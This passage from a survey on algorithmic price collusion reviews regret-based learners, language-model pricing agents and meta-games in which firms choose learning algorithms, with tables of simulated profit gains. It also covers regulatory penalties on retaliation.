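so that $X$ is exactly 1 with probability $1/e\approx0.37$. The average price is $2/e\approx0.74$, and each firm earns 0.37. A firm that always charged 0.50 would win whenever $X$ was higher, about 74% of the time, and would also earn 0.37. The same holds for every other fixed price in this range, so neither firm has any external regret. Together they earn 74% of monopoly profit.

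Minimizing swap regret rules out this outcome because a firm can undercut a rival whose price keeps moving by correcting each of its own prices separately, which it can't do with one fixed price. Whenever $X$ is 1, which happens in 37% of periods, a firm could charge 0.99 instead and sell the whole unit rather than half, gaining 0.49. Once no firm charges 1, the same correction applies to the next price down. Maiti and colleagues prove that, in any correlated equilibrium between firms with equal costs, each firm earns at most the profit from a margin of one grid step.

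A single firm with no swap regret may not be enough to bring prices down. For constant demand, Maiti and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which one firm has no swap regret, the other has no external regret, and both earn a substantial share of monopoly profit. With three or more firms, prices are forced down if any two have no swap regret. If the firms are only guaranteed to have no external regret, adding competitors lowers joint profits. Extending the example to $n$ firms gives joint profits of $n e^{1-n}$ of the monopoly level, or about 41% with three firms and 9% with five.

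A guarantee of vanishing external regret does not by itself rule out high prices. Exp3 has this guarantee, but its mean-based version provably ends near the Nash price. When two firms' costs differ, algorithms with no swap regret can also lead to different correlated equilibria. In Maiti and colleagues' simulations, two firms with costs of 0 and 1 used the same algorithm. The low-cost firm could have charged close to 1, but its most common price was about 0.8, and this price varied with the firms' learning rates.

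### Language-model agents

A pricing agent built on a language model usually adapts through its prompts, which contain recent market results and the model's earlier notes, while the model's weights stay fixed during selling. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies such agents in duopolies with identical products, where the firm with the lower price serves the whole market.

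The researchers first ran seven standard learners against one another and themselves for ten million periods, with ten seeds per pair. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended near the lowest price. When UCB played itself, the price ended at 0.93 on a scale from marginal cost (0) to the highest allowed price (1). NashConv, the sum of the firms' possible gains from deviating, was largest for this pair. Pairs of learners that see only their own results took a median of 600,000 periods to reach competitive prices.

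The language-model results depend on how a firm connects the model to the market. Two agents kept prices high when each read the raw price history, including its rival's prices, and set a price every period. Two agents moved towards the competitive price when each instead read a summary of its own profits every 25 periods and returned probabilities over a list of prices. A simple program reproduced much of the behaviour in this second setup by favouring recently profitable prices, trying few higher ones, and otherwise changing its probabilities slowly.

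When different versions competed, prices sometimes followed a cycle. One agent held a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it. The first then either briefly lowered its price to win sales or returned to the top of the range. Both could keep their prices above cost this way. Bichler and colleagues tested the standard learners with NashConv, but argue that the price patterns of language-model agents need not be stationary equilibria.

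Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, mixed language models from different companies in a logit market with four firms, where the Nash price is 1.331 and the monopoly price is 2.054. The agents used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model, all with reasoning set as low as possible. Each agent saw the last 20 periods and its own short notes. Lee ran 11 combinations of models 20 times each, with 200 periods per run.

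In markets where all four firms used the same model, the profit gain was 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini, 24% for DeepSeek and zero for GPT. The GPT agents gained nothing because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and they lost customers, not because they competed. Mixing models did not generally lower profits. Markets with Gemini earned more than expected from the same-model results, and those with Claude earned less. Only the market with one agent of each model was significantly less profitable than the average same-model market. Having two GPT agents in a market was enough to keep prices from settling.

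In mixed markets, the models that raised prices most earned least. Gemini set the highest opening price, but DeepSeek and Claude undercut it by a few cents and earned more. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. Lee calculates that a firm can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50 while three rivals charge the monopoly price. If the rivals responded to such a deep cut as rarely as Gemini responded to new undercuts, the cut would probably be profitable.

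Lee measures prices, profits and whether markets settle, but not whether each agent's strategy is a best response to the others. An exact test would be hard because an agent's next price depends on 20 periods of prices and its own notes, and the model samples its answers at random. Training a new learner against the agents would at least give a lower bound on how much an agent could gain by changing its strategy.

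The table puts the main results side by side. Figures are profit gains unless it says otherwise.

| Learner | Market | Result relative to the Nash price | Equilibrium check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learning (Deng and colleagues) | Logit duopoly, 15 prices | Above, 0.6 | None in self-play; new learners exploited the frozen policies |
| PPO and DQN (Deng and colleagues) | Logit duopoly, 15 prices | At or near, 0 and 0.1 | None |
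| Soft actor-critic (Frick) | Logit duopoly, continuous prices | Above, 0.3 on average | Forced one-period deviation, unprofitable in 36% of tests |
| PPO and DQN (Friedrich and colleagues) | Logit duopoly, limited stock, 20 periods | Above, index 0.43 and 0.23 | Forced one-period deviation; a DQN deviator broke even |
| DQN (Zai and Berry) | Congested service, two firms | At the higher of two Nash prices without memory; sometimes above with it | Comparison with one-shot equilibria |
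| Exp3, epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner) | Five duopolies, 21 prices | Near | Comparison with one-shot equilibria |
| UCB against itself (Bichler and colleagues) | Identical products, two firms | Far above, price index 0.93 | NashConv, which found large gains from deviating |
| No external regret (Maiti and colleagues) | Identical products | Can be far above | Coarse correlated equilibrium, by proof |
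| No swap regret (Maiti and colleagues) | Identical products, equal costs | Within about one grid step | Correlated equilibrium, by proof |
| Language model, new price every period (Bichler and colleagues) | Identical products, two firms | Above | Price patterns that need not be equilibria |
| Language model, probabilities every 25 periods (Bichler and colleagues) | Identical products, two firms | Moves towards it | Comparison with the one-shot equilibrium |
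| Four language models, each against itself (Lee) | Logit, four firms | Above, 0.79 to 0.24; GPT above the monopoly price with no gain | None |

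## When firms choose their learning algorithms

Most of the simulations so far gave every firm the same algorithm with the same settings. *Artificial Collusion* objects that this treats firms as committed to one algorithm, although each could switch to another. Two firms using the same algorithm may keep prices high even if neither has a reason to keep using it.

In the meta-game, each firm chooses a learning algorithm, or the settings of one, and its payoff is the profit it earns when the chosen algorithms compete. A pair of algorithms is a Nash equilibrium of the meta-game if neither firm could earn more by switching to another available algorithm, so a pair that is an equilibrium may stop being one when more algorithms are made available. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) distinguishes between both firms choosing at once and one firm committing first. In the studies below,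 both choose at once.

### A menu of two

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, measured such payoffs in the logit duopoly with 15 prices. When both firms have a unit cost of 0.8, the competitive profit is 0.24 and the monopoly profit is 0.41. Suppose each firm can either start a fast Q-learner from a random table or load a table from an earlier training run and let it keep learning at the same rate. The average profits per period over 10,000 periods are:

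| | Firm 2 starts from a random table | Firm 2 loads a trained table |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 starts from a random table | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.30, 0.37 |
| Firm 1 loads a trained table | 0.37, 0.30 | 0.32, 0.32 |

If both firms start randomly, the simulated profit gain is about 65%. But each firm earns more by loading the trained table, whatever its rival does, so the choice of algorithm is a prisoner's dilemma. In the only equilibrium, both firms load trained tables and the profit gain falls to about 47%. Prices remain well above the competitive level even though neither firm makes the inferior choice of starting randomly.

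### Choosing the settings

*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) models two firms that have no costs and choose whole-number prices from 0 to 6. The cheaper firm serves the whole market, and demand is 6 minus its price. Each firm runs a Q-learner that remembers its rival's last price. The firm's designer picks one of ten values for each of the learning rate, the exploration probability and the discount factor, which gives 1,000 possible settings. The researchers simulated each of the million pairs of settings 40 times, for 40,000 periods each time. A designer's payoff is the average profit over the whole run, so it includes any profit lost to exploration. Once the payoff table is complete, one can find the equilibria by looking up best responses.

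Carissimo and colleagues found one equilibrium, in which both firms choose a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration probability of 0.278 and a discount factor of 0.22. These firms charge a random price in more than a quarter of all periods and care little about the future. Carissimo and colleagues describe their profits as slightly above competitive. That description is imprecise on so coarse a price grid, where both firms charging 1 is already a one-shot equilibrium that earns each firm 2.5, or 56% of the monopoly profit.

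Prices were never fully competitive when each firm's algorithm settings were the best response to the other's. Some pairs of firms that hardly learned or explored did price competitively, but both firms could have gained by changing their settings.

The Pareto-efficient pairs of settings were all asymmetric. One firm learned fast, explored often and put a high value on future profits, while the other did the opposite and earned more. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that steady high prices require designers to coordinate on the settings. They call this coordination algorithm orchestration and would treat it as explicit collusion. They are especially concerned about platforms that supply pricing software to competing sellers.

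The conclusion is too strong because every setting on the menu keeps exploration constant, whereas the steady high prices of Calvano and colleagues came from exploration that fades. The meta-game therefore can't show that a firm would abandon fading exploration if its rival used it.

The equilibrium also depends on the scoring. When Carissimo and colleagues scored the final frozen tables instead of the whole run, the equilibrium moved to a discount factor of 0.99 and an exploration probability of 0.44. They regard this scoring as a form of coordination because it assumes that the programs train together at no cost.

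They also propose a test in which regulators would treat noisy, similar and low prices as consistent with independent design, and other patterns as signs of coordination. But in a real market, two firms might charge different prices simply because their costs differ.

### Choosing a trained policy

Luo and colleagues let training be free but make firms pay for everything that happens after launch. They proceeded in four steps:

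1. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learners in the logit duopoly, which gave 1,000 policies.
2. They sorted the policies by how much they earned with their training partner and against a best-responding rival. "Colluding" policies did well only with their partner, "robust colluding" policies did well in both tests, and "less colluding" policies earned little with their partner but resisted exploitation better than the colluding ones.
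3. They combined each category with learning rates of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005. A random table with a rate of 0.5 completed a menu of ten.
4. They drew one policy for each option, let every pair play from 100 random starting states, and solved the resulting ten-by-ten game. They repeated this for 40 draws.

Firms never played against the opponents they had trained with, so they had to learn any coordination again. If firms change prices every 15 minutes, 10,000 periods last about three months.

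Some of these games have several equilibria. Luo and colleagues report the one that spreads probability most evenly over the menu:

| Unit costs | Periods | Equilibrium choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 10,000 | Colluding with fast learning 49%, robust colluding 51% |
| 1 and 1 | 3,000 | Robust colluding with slow learning 83%, less colluding 17% |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 10,000 | Robust colluding 53%, colluding 25%, less colluding 23% |
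| 1 and 0.8 | 10,000 | High-cost firm: robust colluding 76%, colluding 24%. Low-cost firm: less colluding 100% |

With unit costs of 1, both firms choosing a colluding policy with fast learning is also an equilibrium. Luo and colleagues put its profit gain at about 70%, but over the whole run each firm earns about 0.28 per period, a gain of only about 50%, probably because the firms need time to adapt to each other. Either gain contradicts the claim that high prices always need coordinated settings, since each firm picks its best option independently.

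Lower costs for both firms make undercutting more tempting and reduce profit gains. Unequal costs have a stronger effect. The low-cost firm plays competitively, and Luo and colleagues conclude that collusion no longer persists. In the most likely pairing, the high-cost firm earns 0.19 and the low-cost firm 0.36, compared with competitive profits of 0.17 and 0.31. The firms still gain about a quarter of the extra profit from monopoly pricing, but this is far below the 76% that Calvano and colleagues found with a larger cost gap and otherwise identical settings.

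Luo and colleagues built similar menus for two other kinds of learner. Policies trained with UCB kept prices higher than Q-learning did, but other learners could exploit them. When the menu also included a Q-learner with a random table, that option had 48% of the weight in the equilibrium mixture. The other menu had six agents based on GPT-5 mini, which played a small game with four prices and 50 periods. The best pairing combined two agents with different prompts and histories, and each earned 0.31, a profit gain of about 76%.

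With these menus, the firms are still similar in some ways. Except for the random tables, every Q-learning policy comes from the same training procedure, in which two learners with identical settings play each other in the market where they will later compete. A firm whose rival trained in some other way might face a different game.

### Choosing how fast to learn

Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, study a market where learning always ends at the competitive price and firms can choose only how quickly they reach it.

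Each firm has a high and a low price, with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs $T>R>P>S$ used earlier. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities with which firms 1 and 2 charge the high price. Each program keeps moving in the direction that raises its current profit, so until $x$ reaches zero,

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\frac{\gamma_1}{2}\Big[(T-R)\,y+(P-S)(1-y)\Big].$$

The term in brackets is firm 1's gain from charging the low price, given how often its rival charges the high one. The firm chooses the speed $\gamma_1$ in advance to maximise its discounted profit along the whole path.

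If a firm gains at least as much from undercutting a high-price rival as from matching a low-price one ($T-R\ge P-S$), a faster firm always earns more. It takes customers sooner, and its low price slows its rival's adjustment or leaves it unchanged. Both firms want to be the faster one, so the meta-game has no equilibrium unless something caps the speed, in which case both choose the maximum speed.

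If $T-R<P-S$, a firm that cuts its price sooner also makes its rival cut sooner, which shortens the profitable period. In the main example, $T=9$, $R=8$, $P=-1$ and $S=-3$, both firms start with a 90% chance of charging the high price, and the discount rate is 1. The best reply to a rival with speed 1 is a speed of 0.908, and in equilibrium both firms choose a speed of about 0.479. High prices then disappear after about 2.5 units of time, compared with 1.2 if both firms choose speed 1. By the model's equations, each firm's discounted payoff is about 4.3 at the equilibrium and 2.5 if both choose speed 1. The equilibrium speed is proportional to the discount rate, so more patient firms learn more slowly.

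The logit duopoly with prices of 1.925 and 1.473 is of this second type, since $T-R$ is 0.03 and $P-S$ is 0.105. But a slow equilibrium also requires that a firm lose enough profit when its rival switches to the low price. The condition in the paper's appendix can hold for these payoffs only if $T-P$ is at least about 1.8 times $P-S$, and here it is 1.4 times. The theorem therefore doesn't predict deliberately slow learning at these two prices, though it might at others. The model also leaves out randomness, memory and more than two prices.

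### Several equilibria in the meta-game

The meta-game can have several equilibria of its own, and the problem of selecting one then returns one level up. To see this in the logit duopoly with unit costs of 0.8, replace the trained table in the first example with a less colluding policy that learns at a rate of only 0.005:

| | Firm 2 starts from a random table | Firm 2 uses the slow, less colluding policy |
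|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 starts from a random table | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.28, 0.31 |
| Firm 1 uses the slow, less colluding policy | 0.31, 0.28 | 0.29, 0.29 |

There are now two equilibria. In one, both firms start from random tables and the profit gain is about 65%. In the other, both use the slow policy and the profit gain is about 30%. A firm does better starting from a random table if it thinks its rival will do so with a probability above about 0.2. When firms choose from the full menu of ten, only the low-profit equilibrium remains, because the robust colluding policy exploits a firm that starts from a random table.

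With unit costs of 1, the ten-option game has a pure equilibrium at about 70% and a mixed one at about 50%. Adding options can also remove the profitable outcome. When Luo and colleagues included tables with lower starting values, which reflect a more pessimistic view of the rival, the equilibrium they reported gave each firm about a quarter of the extra profit from monopoly pricing. Their rule for choosing which equilibrium to report is a convention for comparing strategies and doesn't predict which equilibrium firms would reach.

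*Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler set of choices. Each firm adds a fixed bonus to the Q-values of some actions, for example the cooperative ones, and chooses the size of the bonus. A firm with a very large bonus can be exploited, because an unbiased rival eventually learns that defecting is profitable. A moderate bonus can raise a firm's own profit because it shortens the phases in which both firms are stuck at low prices. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, the equilibrium bonuses kept prices mostly above the Nash level, even though the learners had no memory. Compte notes that there may sometimes be several equilibrium bonus sizes.

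In another meta-game, where drivers choose routes, *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) found no symmetric equilibrium in pure strategies, because low learning rates were the best reply to high ones and high rates were the best reply to low ones. So the single equilibrium that Carissimo and colleagues found for their menu and market is not a general property of meta-games.

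Compte suggests that firms could find good settings by comparing versions of their software in the market. This comparison would be another learning process, with its own starting points and basins of attraction.

### Penalising retaliation

A regulator or platform could also restrict what the algorithms learn. In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) leave the market unchanged and change the learners in two ways.

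The first is a penalty for reacting to price cuts. The program compares the prices a firm charges after its rival has priced below the recent median with the prices it charges otherwise. It measures the difference between the two distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), multiplies that difference by a weight $\lambda$, and subtracts the result from the firm's reward. A firm that always charges the Nash price receives no penalty.

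The second change gives each learner five invented observations every 100 periods, in which it undercuts its rival and the rival doesn't retaliate. This is necessary because two firms that always charge the monopoly price also incur no penalty.

In the logit duopoly, with 20 runs per treatment, the results were:

| Treatment | Average prices | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.81 and 1.82 | 88% |
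| Platform gives prominence according to current prices | 1.45 and 1.72 | 7% |
| Platform also takes past prices into account | 1.52 and 1.57 | 4% |
| Penalty ($\lambda=0.2$) and invented experience | 1.473 and 1.475 | 0.3% |

The platform rules applied only during training, and the firms then competed without them. The penalty had almost no effect at $\lambda=0.05$. With three firms, the combined treatment needed $\lambda=0.5$ to bring the profit gain close to zero. The combined treatment also worked in a Cournot market and substantially reduced the profits of DQN learners.

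The invented experience had little effect without the penalty, and the penalty alone removed only part of the extra profit. Yet when Sivachandran and Paleja trained firms with a strong penalty alone and then forced one to cut its price, its rival no longer reacted. This suggests that some of the high prices didn't depend on retaliation, which fits the finding that most trained Q-learners don't play best responses.

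Sivachandran and Paleja prove that a large enough penalty eliminates every equilibrium that relies on punishment. For monopoly pricing backed by a grim trigger, the proof requires a penalty weight of about 3 on their scale, but the experiments used at most 0.5, so the evidence that the method works at those lower weights comes from the simulations. The proof also covers only two firms and does not apply to the invented experience, which requires the program to know the demand function.

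The two firms earn far less with the treatment, so they have no reason to adopt it together. The experiments apply it to every firm in the market and don't measure what one firm could gain by removing it while its rival kept it.
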